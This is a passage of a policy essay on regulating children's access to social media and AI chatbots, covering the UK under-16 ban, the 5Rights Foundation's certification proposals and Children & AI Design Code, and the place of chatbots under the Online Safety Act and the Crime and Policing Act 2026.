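Many parents and politicians had already lost patience. On 21 January 2026 the Lords defeated the government by 261 votes to 150 on Lord Nash's amendment for an under-16 ban (UK Parliament, *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill*, 2026). The next day the Conservative Party said in *Conservatives win first step in protecting kids online* (2026) that "we do not need more evidence or more consultations".

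In the same debate, Kidron agreed with every objection that child safety organisations had raised: a ban is blunt, leaves the causes of harm in place, burdens families and abandons 16- and 17-year-olds. But she told MPs in March that, although she had "never supported a ban in my life", she had supported this one in the Lords and would do so again. She hoped it would lead to rules that allowed companies access to children only if they met certain standards.

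Supporters of a ban have a serious argument that regulation takes too long. By Kidron's count the Online Safety Act took eight years and its codes another two, so a child who was eight when the work started was an adult before the codes took effect. Becky Foljambe, a GP who founded Health Professionals for Safer Screens, told the March hearing that regulation was failing to catch companies at the point of harm and that children needed both regulation and a ban. Frank Young of the parents' charity Parentkind said 67% of parents backed a full ban, partly because it would spare them from being the ones to say no.

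Their evidence was better on public demand than on effects. When the committee's chair asked Young for studies, he offered more polling, and Foljambe conceded that little research looks at children's health outcomes, though she considered clinical experience sufficient. MPs also pressed both witnesses on what counted as social media. Young wanted WhatsApp included, and Foljambe thought the rule might extend to messaging in games. One MP, Allison Gardner, worried that they were proposing a ban before defining what it would ban.

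On 15 June 2026 the government announced that it would go ahead with a ban on social media for under-16s. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) set out a ban modelled on Australia's, covering platforms such as TikTok, YouTube, Instagram, Snapchat, Facebook and X. That version left out messaging services such as WhatsApp, and ministers widened it in November. The government expected to bring the rules to Parliament before Christmas and have them in force in spring 2027.

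The plan includes a good deal of design regulation. For under-16s, it also blocks livestreaming and contact from strangers on a wider range of services, including gaming sites. The same restrictions will be on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds, so that protection does not end when a child turns 16. Ministers said they would consider overnight curfews and breaks in infinite scrolling for everyone under 18.

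Australia's experience so far supports neither side decisively. Julie Inman Grant, its online safety regulator, told MPs that platforms deactivated or restricted 4.7 million accounts in the first two days. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged eight to 15, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to how many children stopped using the services. Viscount Colville told the Lords that headspace, an Australian youth mental health charity, had seen 3,000 young people since the ban began, and that 10% cited the ban as one reason their mental health had worsened. These young people were already seeking help, so the figure can't be applied to teenagers in general. He also reported that some were moving to AI services.

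### Banning the company or banning the child

5Rights Foundation's *Access restrictions to protect children and their rights in the digital environment* argues that children should not be banned from the digital world, "but companies that exploit them should be banned from accessing them". Regulators would shut non-compliant companies out of the market without placing a new burden on parents or children.

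The same position includes an age limit. By default, children under 13 would have no access to personalised services, including social media and many games and AI chatbots. Older children would have access, with restrictions on high-risk features that vary by age. The choice of 13 is a little surprising, since 5Rights rejects the same threshold in American privacy law. Protection ends at 13 under that law, whereas 5Rights would have access begin at 13, but it still needs to explain why 13 is the right age.

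Both the ban and 5Rights' limit would keep a 12-year-old off social media, and both depend on age checks that work. Kim Sylwander, a researcher at the Digital Futures for Children centre, told MPs that 82% of children aged 10 to 12 already use social media despite the platforms' minimum age of 13. 5Rights' limit is stricter in some respects, because it would also keep her out of a personalised game that the June version of the ban would let her play with some features blocked.

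The ban and 5Rights' policy differ mainly in how they treat children aged 13 to 15. The ban requires TikTok to exclude a 14-year-old however safe it makes its feed. 5Rights' policy would let TikTok admit her once it had removed or restricted the dangerous features, which would give it a commercial reason to do so. The ban removes that reason for her age group, though the rules for 16- and 17-year-olds preserve some of it. If no large platform met 5Rights' standard, she would be just as excluded as under the ban, but TikTok could still admit her later by meeting the standard.

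That distinction also depends on a regulator being able to shut a company out, and Ofcom's power to do so is limited. Griffiths (2026), who heads Ofcom's online safety work, explained in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to the Lords committee, that Ofcom can start the court process for blocking or disrupting a service only while the service is breaking its duties. A site can therefore avoid an order by blocking British users, then return later. Ofcom also can't obtain such an order merely because a company has failed to pay a fine. Griffiths proposed changing both rules. Until Parliament does so, stopping a multinational from serving a 14-year-old will be harder than denying her an account.

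### Europe and pre-certification

The European Union began with design rules. Article 28 of its Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to children to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines for meeting this requirement, which recommend making accounts private by default, turning off features such as autoplay and rewards for daily use ("streaks"), and relying less on tracking behaviour to recommend content. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies with Article 28. In September 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised a panel of experts to advise on a minimum age for social media.

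5Rights responded to the push for an age limit by demanding pre-certification. Its *170+ organisations and experts call for tech to be certified as safe* presents a joint statement to von der Leyen from 99 organisations and 74 experts. The signatories asked for independent risk assessments and certification before launch, audits afterwards, and a default ban on processing the data of children under 13. Companies that failed to comply would lose access to the EU market, and their directors could be personally liable.

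Outside assessment would go well beyond the Online Safety Act, under which companies assess their own risks. Sylwander told MPs that companies always seem to rate themselves low risk, and an outside assessor would make that harder. It would also put the burden of proof on the company before a child uses the product, which addresses the complaint that regulators act years too late.

A certificate is harder to design for a social network than for a car seat, because the company can change its recommender the week after the inspection. Much would therefore depend on the audits. The assessor also needs a standard, and setting one for a safe feed reopens the argument over content. Such choices need care for a legal reason too. Woods told MPs that under human rights law, a measure that restricts expression without achieving its purpose is disproportionate.

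Cost could also push companies to exclude under-18s. Leanda Barrington-Leach, 5Rights' executive director, wants the requirement to cover services "both big and small". A large platform can pay for an assessment and wait for the result, but a volunteer-run forum for young astronomers might bar under-18s instead, and those teenagers would lose access to a service that had never exploited them.

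## Extending the approach to AI, 2022 to 2026

Anyone who certifies a service as safe needs a way to examine the software behind it. In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 5Rights Foundation proposed one in *Shedding light on AI*, which sets out four steps for a regulator investigating an automated system. Rebekah Tromble, a professor at George Washington University, developed the steps.

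The regulator first asks what the designers wanted the system to do, who decided this and how the aim changed over time. It then examines the data they used, including any rough substitutes they had to use. Next it studies the model to learn what the system optimises for and how heavily it weights each input. Finally it looks at the system's outputs and their effects on users and society. Investigators would interview staff, read internal emails, analyse code and run their own tests.

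In the paper's account, investigators notice harm at the fourth step and use the other three to explain it. A regulator that saw only the 13-year-old's feed might order the company to remove some of the fasting videos. If it also read the design documents, it might find that the company had set the system to maximise watch time. 5Rights wanted regulators to have a duty as well as the power to investigate, because few children can recognise what an algorithm is doing to them, let alone challenge it.

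The charity also lobbied the EU over its AI Act. 5Rights Foundation's *Children's rights and AI oversight* argued that the Act should treat every system likely to affect children as high-risk by default. The EU instead classified systems as high-risk mainly by what people use them for.

### The Children & AI Design Code

In March 2025 the charity turned the regulator's questions into instructions for companies and public bodies. 5Rights Foundation's *Children & AI Design Code* is voluntary, although it says "must" throughout. It applies to any AI system that affects children in at least one of five ways:

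- The training data include children's data, as when an image generator learns from photographs of children.
- The system shapes a child's experience of a product, for instance by deciding when to send notifications.
- Children are likely to engage with it, directly or indirectly. They may use a search engine or walk through a space under automated surveillance.
- Its outputs are likely to affect them, as when health software chooses which groups to vaccinate.
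- It influences adults' decisions about them, as when a school uses it to predict academic potential.

The AI Code has a much wider scope than the Age Appropriate Design Code (AADC), which covers services that children are likely to use. The AI Code can cover a child who has never used a computer.

Such a system has to meet nine criteria. It must be developmentally appropriate, lawful, safe, fair, reliable, transparent, and accountable, and it must provide redress and uphold children's rights. Some of these are fairly concrete. Reliability includes a human being able to take control, and redress means a child or parent can complain without logging in. Fairness is much vaguer, since it requires outcomes that are "just and equitable" for children.

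The organisation applies the criteria across nine stages, which it may revisit in any order.

1. **Preparation.** It assembles a team that includes experts in child development as well as engineers, and puts a senior leader in charge.
2. **Intentions.** The team states exactly what the system is for. In one of the Code's examples, an education department says it wants to save teachers from taking the register, but its system would also track pupils around the school and predict their attainment.
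3. **Data.** The team checks where the data came from, whether it may lawfully use them, and whether they represent the children concerned.
4. **Development.** It examines what the model optimises for and tests the effects on children, sometimes with simulated child users.
5. **Deployment.** It writes a launch report that lists unresolved risks and any disagreements within the team.
6. **Monitoring.** It watches for unexpected harm after launch and keeps a way to override the system.
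7. **Transparency.** It explains the system and its risks to outsiders, including children.
8. **User reports and redress.** It gives children a simple way to complain and tells them what it decided.
9. **Retirement.** It plans how to withdraw the system safely. The Code's example is software for planning children's chemotherapy that a breakthrough in leukaemia treatment has made dangerous.

The Code requires a company's executive leadership, including the chief executive, to approve the work at almost every stage, often in writing. After an accident, executives would find it hard to say that nobody had told them about the risk, but the approval still comes from inside the company. Although the Code requires independent assessment when high-risk systems are monitored and encourages it elsewhere, it mostly leaves companies to judge their own conformity. 5Rights later asked the EU to require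 outside certification for digital services instead.

Under the strictest rule, an organisation that can't make a system conform must narrow it so that it no longer affects children, or not build it. Small companies get no exemption. A start-up's image generator needs protections against child abuse images as robust as a large company's, but a parcel-delivery chatbot may need no extra measures, even if a large company runs it.

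Narrowing does little to help the developer of a general-purpose model. If the model learned from children's photographs or posts, it counts as affecting children under the first of the five tests, even if no child ever uses it. The Code allows some uncertainty about training data if the developer compensates with more testing and tighter limits on reuse and does not rely entirely on fixes after launch. How strict the rule is therefore depends on how much uncertainty an assessor would accept about a very large collection of web pages.

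The Code acknowledges "existential risks", among which it rather oddly includes job displacement alongside loss of human control and malicious attacks. It concentrates on "more quotidian" risks, such as unfair decisions, loss of privacy and compulsive use, which is sensible for a document addressed to product teams. The two kinds of risk overlap in places. For instance, the monitoring stage calls for kill switches or other means of override, especially in systems that act autonomously.

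### Friend suggestions under the Code

One case study concerns a social media service that wants users to accept more of its friend suggestions. More connections would give the service more data for advertising, keep people on the platform longer and help it sell paid filters. Its engineers design the suggestion model to favour accounts that post the kind of material a user watches in sessions of an hour or more, use paid filters, or are most likely to accept a follow request. The pool of accounts it draws on includes children's, and the company has little certainty about any user's age.

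Suppose the 13-year-old posts workout clips. If a man often watches such clips, the model is likely to suggest her to him, and it may suggest him to her. The instruction to favour people who accept requests makes this worse, because it favours the least cautious children. Once she follows him, some of the safeguards on private messaging no longer apply, and he can message her.

The Code recommends that the team return to the intentions stage, because it should have considered safety before writing any instructions. The team should take legal advice on whether the EU's Digital Services Act permits this use of children's accounts, and apply the same protection in every market. It should either exclude children from the recommendation logic or write exceptions for them into it, and stop treating a follow as evidence that private messages are safe. It should also improve its age checks or give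 all users the highest level of protection.

All of this is clearly design regulation, because nobody has to judge individual posts. It also means the company grows less than it wanted. Under the Code, teams should put children's best interests first even when these conflict with business goals, but the Code gives companies little reason to do so because it is voluntary.

### From feeds to chatbots

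Much of the Code comes from the AADC, including protective default settings, coverage up to 18, and the choice between checking ages and protecting everyone. Under the Code, organisations should follow the British standards where local law has no equivalent.

The Code's rules on training data go further. Developers may not track children to gather data for building AI systems, or buy or sell children's data for that purpose. The Code's attention to supply chains is also new. A homework app may run on another company's model, which may have been trained on data that a third company collected. The Code requires each organisation to check its suppliers and, where possible, bind its customers by contract.

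The Code also warns that children form relationships with chatbots, which makes them vulnerable to dangerous advice. It adds that a child who finds a chatbot easier company may get too little practice at friendships with other children, which are turbulent and require compromise. The Code presents this as a possibility, and the long-term effects are still uncertain.

Many children might be affected. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published in November, found that young people were leading the adoption of chatbots in Britain. According to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, the research found that 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used one in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. More than a third of the children who used chatbots did so daily. Over half used them for homework or hobbies, while 9% of users aged eight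 to 17, a small share but still a lot of children, had turned to one for company or someone to talk to.

### Is a chatbot's answer design or content?

A chatbot writes its own answers, whereas a video service's software only selects from other people's videos. If the 13-year-old closes her feed and asks a chatbot how little she can eat without fainting, the danger comes from the reply itself, not from a feature like autoplay that could be switched off.

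Limits on memory and session length are the easiest to defend as design rules. A company can stop a chatbot from storing a child's conversations, or make it pause after an hour, without reading them. But if the chatbot doesn't store yesterday's conversation, it also loses the child's mention of fainting, and a fixed time limit could cut her off while she is asking for help. To make exceptions for emergencies, the company would have to examine what she writes.

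Age-related defaults can restrict either a chatbot's features or what it may say. For example, they can turn off voice conversations for under-18s or stop the chatbot from writing them a diet plan.

Simulated affection is harder to regulate through design alone. A design rule could forbid companies to train chatbots to prolong conversations with children, much as it could forbid them to rank videos by predicted watch time. But a rule against a chatbot telling a child it misses her would restrict particular words, even though it concerns the chatbot's manner more than any topic. The Code suggests that if a chatbot's childlike voice creates a risk, its developer can leave children's voices out of the training data. Filtering out affection would be much harder, because a model can learn it from almost any novel.

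Testing before release combines the two. A duty to run tests and record the results is procedural, but someone still has to decide what counts as a pass. A tester who asks the fasting question in a hundred different ways must judge which answers are harmful. The Ninth Circuit objected to California's impact assessments for much the same reason.

This problem appears in the Code's own example of a general-purpose language model, where a code about design also requires better content moderation. The developer expects children to use the model for schoolwork but has no plans to tell them that it makes mistakes or that using it may count as cheating. Clearer warnings would address both. But the developer moderates only illegal content, so the Code directs it to review legal material that could harm children, such as answers about suicide or self-harm. If the developer cannot guarantee that its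 moderation works, it must restrict access by age.

Accepting some limits on chatbot output is less of a concession than accepting limits on social media content, because a developer can change how a chatbot answers before any child asks, and no user loses an audience. The child's right to information still matters, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss eating disorders will also refuse to tell her that fainting is a reason to see a doctor. 5Rights would do better to defend rules for chatbots as product safety measures that include some limits on output than to claim that they don't regulate content.

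### Chatbots in British law

The Online Safety Act was written mainly for search engines and services where users share material with one another. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the Act covers a chatbot if the chatbot, or a service it is part of, fits one of the Act's definitions, and that some chatbots fall outside it. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports that in February 2026 Ofcom continued to investigate the social network X but decided against investigating xAI, which provides Grok as a standalone app. A child's protection could therefore depend on whether she used Grok on X or in the standalone app.

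Kidron, the founder of 5Rights, tried to close the gap through the Crime and Policing Bill. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* reports that on 18 March 2026 the Lords approved amendments that would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The amendments would also make it an offence to supply one without a proper risk assessment. Kidron was therefore asking for both a content rule and a design rule.

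The government preferred to give itself a power to extend the Online Safety Act by regulation. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Kidron complains that this "very broad power is not matched by substance". MLex's *Criminalize unsafe AI chatbots, campaigners urge UK government* (2026) reports that 31 organisations and individuals backed her, arguing that the government's plan did nothing about systemic harms beyond illegal content. They had a point, since diet tips and declarations of affection are not normally illegal. Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons objected instead that chatbots would need tailored rules, which would complicate an Act he already considered too prescriptive.

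The bill became law on 29 April. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) described chatbots as "set to be" brought under the rules on illegal content, with the detail left to later regulations. Law firms' accounts differ on what happened to Kidron's offence. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the Act criminalises making chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) highlights only offences aimed at generators of intimate images and child abuse material, and Clyde & Co may be describing the same offences more loosely.

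### The promised codes on AI and education technology

Data protection law offers another way to regulate chatbots, because a chatbot that stores a child's conversations is processing her personal data. While the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 was going through Parliament, ministers promised statutory codes on AI and on education technology.

According to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a code on AI and automated decisions that includes a part on children's data. The law firm does not expect the code to take effect before 2027. It should carry the same legal weight as the AADC. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK privacy regulator eyes bigger AI role with statutory code, sandbox* that the ICO was also planning research on how AI affects children, which would inform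 the code.

This is the most likely way for ideas from the 5Rights Code to become binding. The Code and the ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions already agree on one important point, that an organisation such as a school or a homework app provider remains responsible for decisions it makes about people with a bought-in tool.

The May regulations do not cover the education technology code, and its timetable is unclear. The case for a code is strong because pupils usually can't refuse the software their school has chosen, a point the ICO made when it audited suppliers. Burges Salmon's *ICO spotlight on Edtech* reports that the auditors found good practice on information security but also recurring gaps in compliance. The audits took place before the 2025 Act strengthened the protection of children's data, so they cannot show whether the new duty has helped.

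### Adoption and criticism

No AI developer, regulator or standards body appears to have adopted the Children & AI Design Code, and 5Rights Foundation names no adopters on its page for the Code. Two directors from the IEEE's standards arm contributed to the Code, and the IEEE turned earlier 5Rights principles into a technical standard in 2021, so it is plausible that it will do the same with the Code. The nearest thing to official backing is for a separate project. The Council of Europe's children's rights committee approved *Feasibility, timeliness and pertinence of elaborating a Child rights impact assessment tool* (2024), a concept note on AI that 5Rights wrote.

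The academics who contributed to the Code are hardly neutral judges of it. One of them, Jun Zhao, leads an Oxford laboratory that works on AI for children. In Oxford CCAI's *Roundtable at 5Rights IGF Panel*, the laboratory welcomed the EU AI Act's ban on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities and cause significant harm, but warned that enforcement would need clearer definitions of vulnerability and significant harm. The Code's own criteria, especially the one on fairness, would also need clearer definitions before a regulator could enforce them.

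Others share the charity's concerns without endorsing its Code. In *Profit over safety*, Euronews reported in July 2026 that a global coalition had accused AI companies of failing children and called for safety measures ahead of a UN summit. Weiner (2026), in *Kids' AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, argued that emotionally engaging chatbots risk manipulating young people. 5Rights makes a similar complaint about the design of feeds.

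The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, wants a lighter approach. In ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argued that many bills copy measures that failed on social media, such as age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. She counted nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in American states and feared that a patchwork of rules would burden companies without protecting children. She wanted legislators to promote transparency, parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

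5Rights agrees with her about transparency and blanket bans. But the Code says that many companies "outsource safety concerns" to parents, who cannot replace careful design. The low take-up of parental controls on social media supports this argument. Even parents who set up the controls cannot see what the developer trained the chatbot to do.

ITIF and 5Rights also disagree about how much evidence a rule needs. ITIF would act on documented harms, whereas 5Rights would make companies look for foreseeable ones before launch. ITIF's approach lets children use a product while researchers gather evidence of harm, which is hard to justify for a chatbot that simulates affection. But someone with enough imagination can foresee almost any harm, and an open-ended duty to look for harms could, like certification, lead developers to exclude under-18s, including the majority who want help with homework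 or hobbies.
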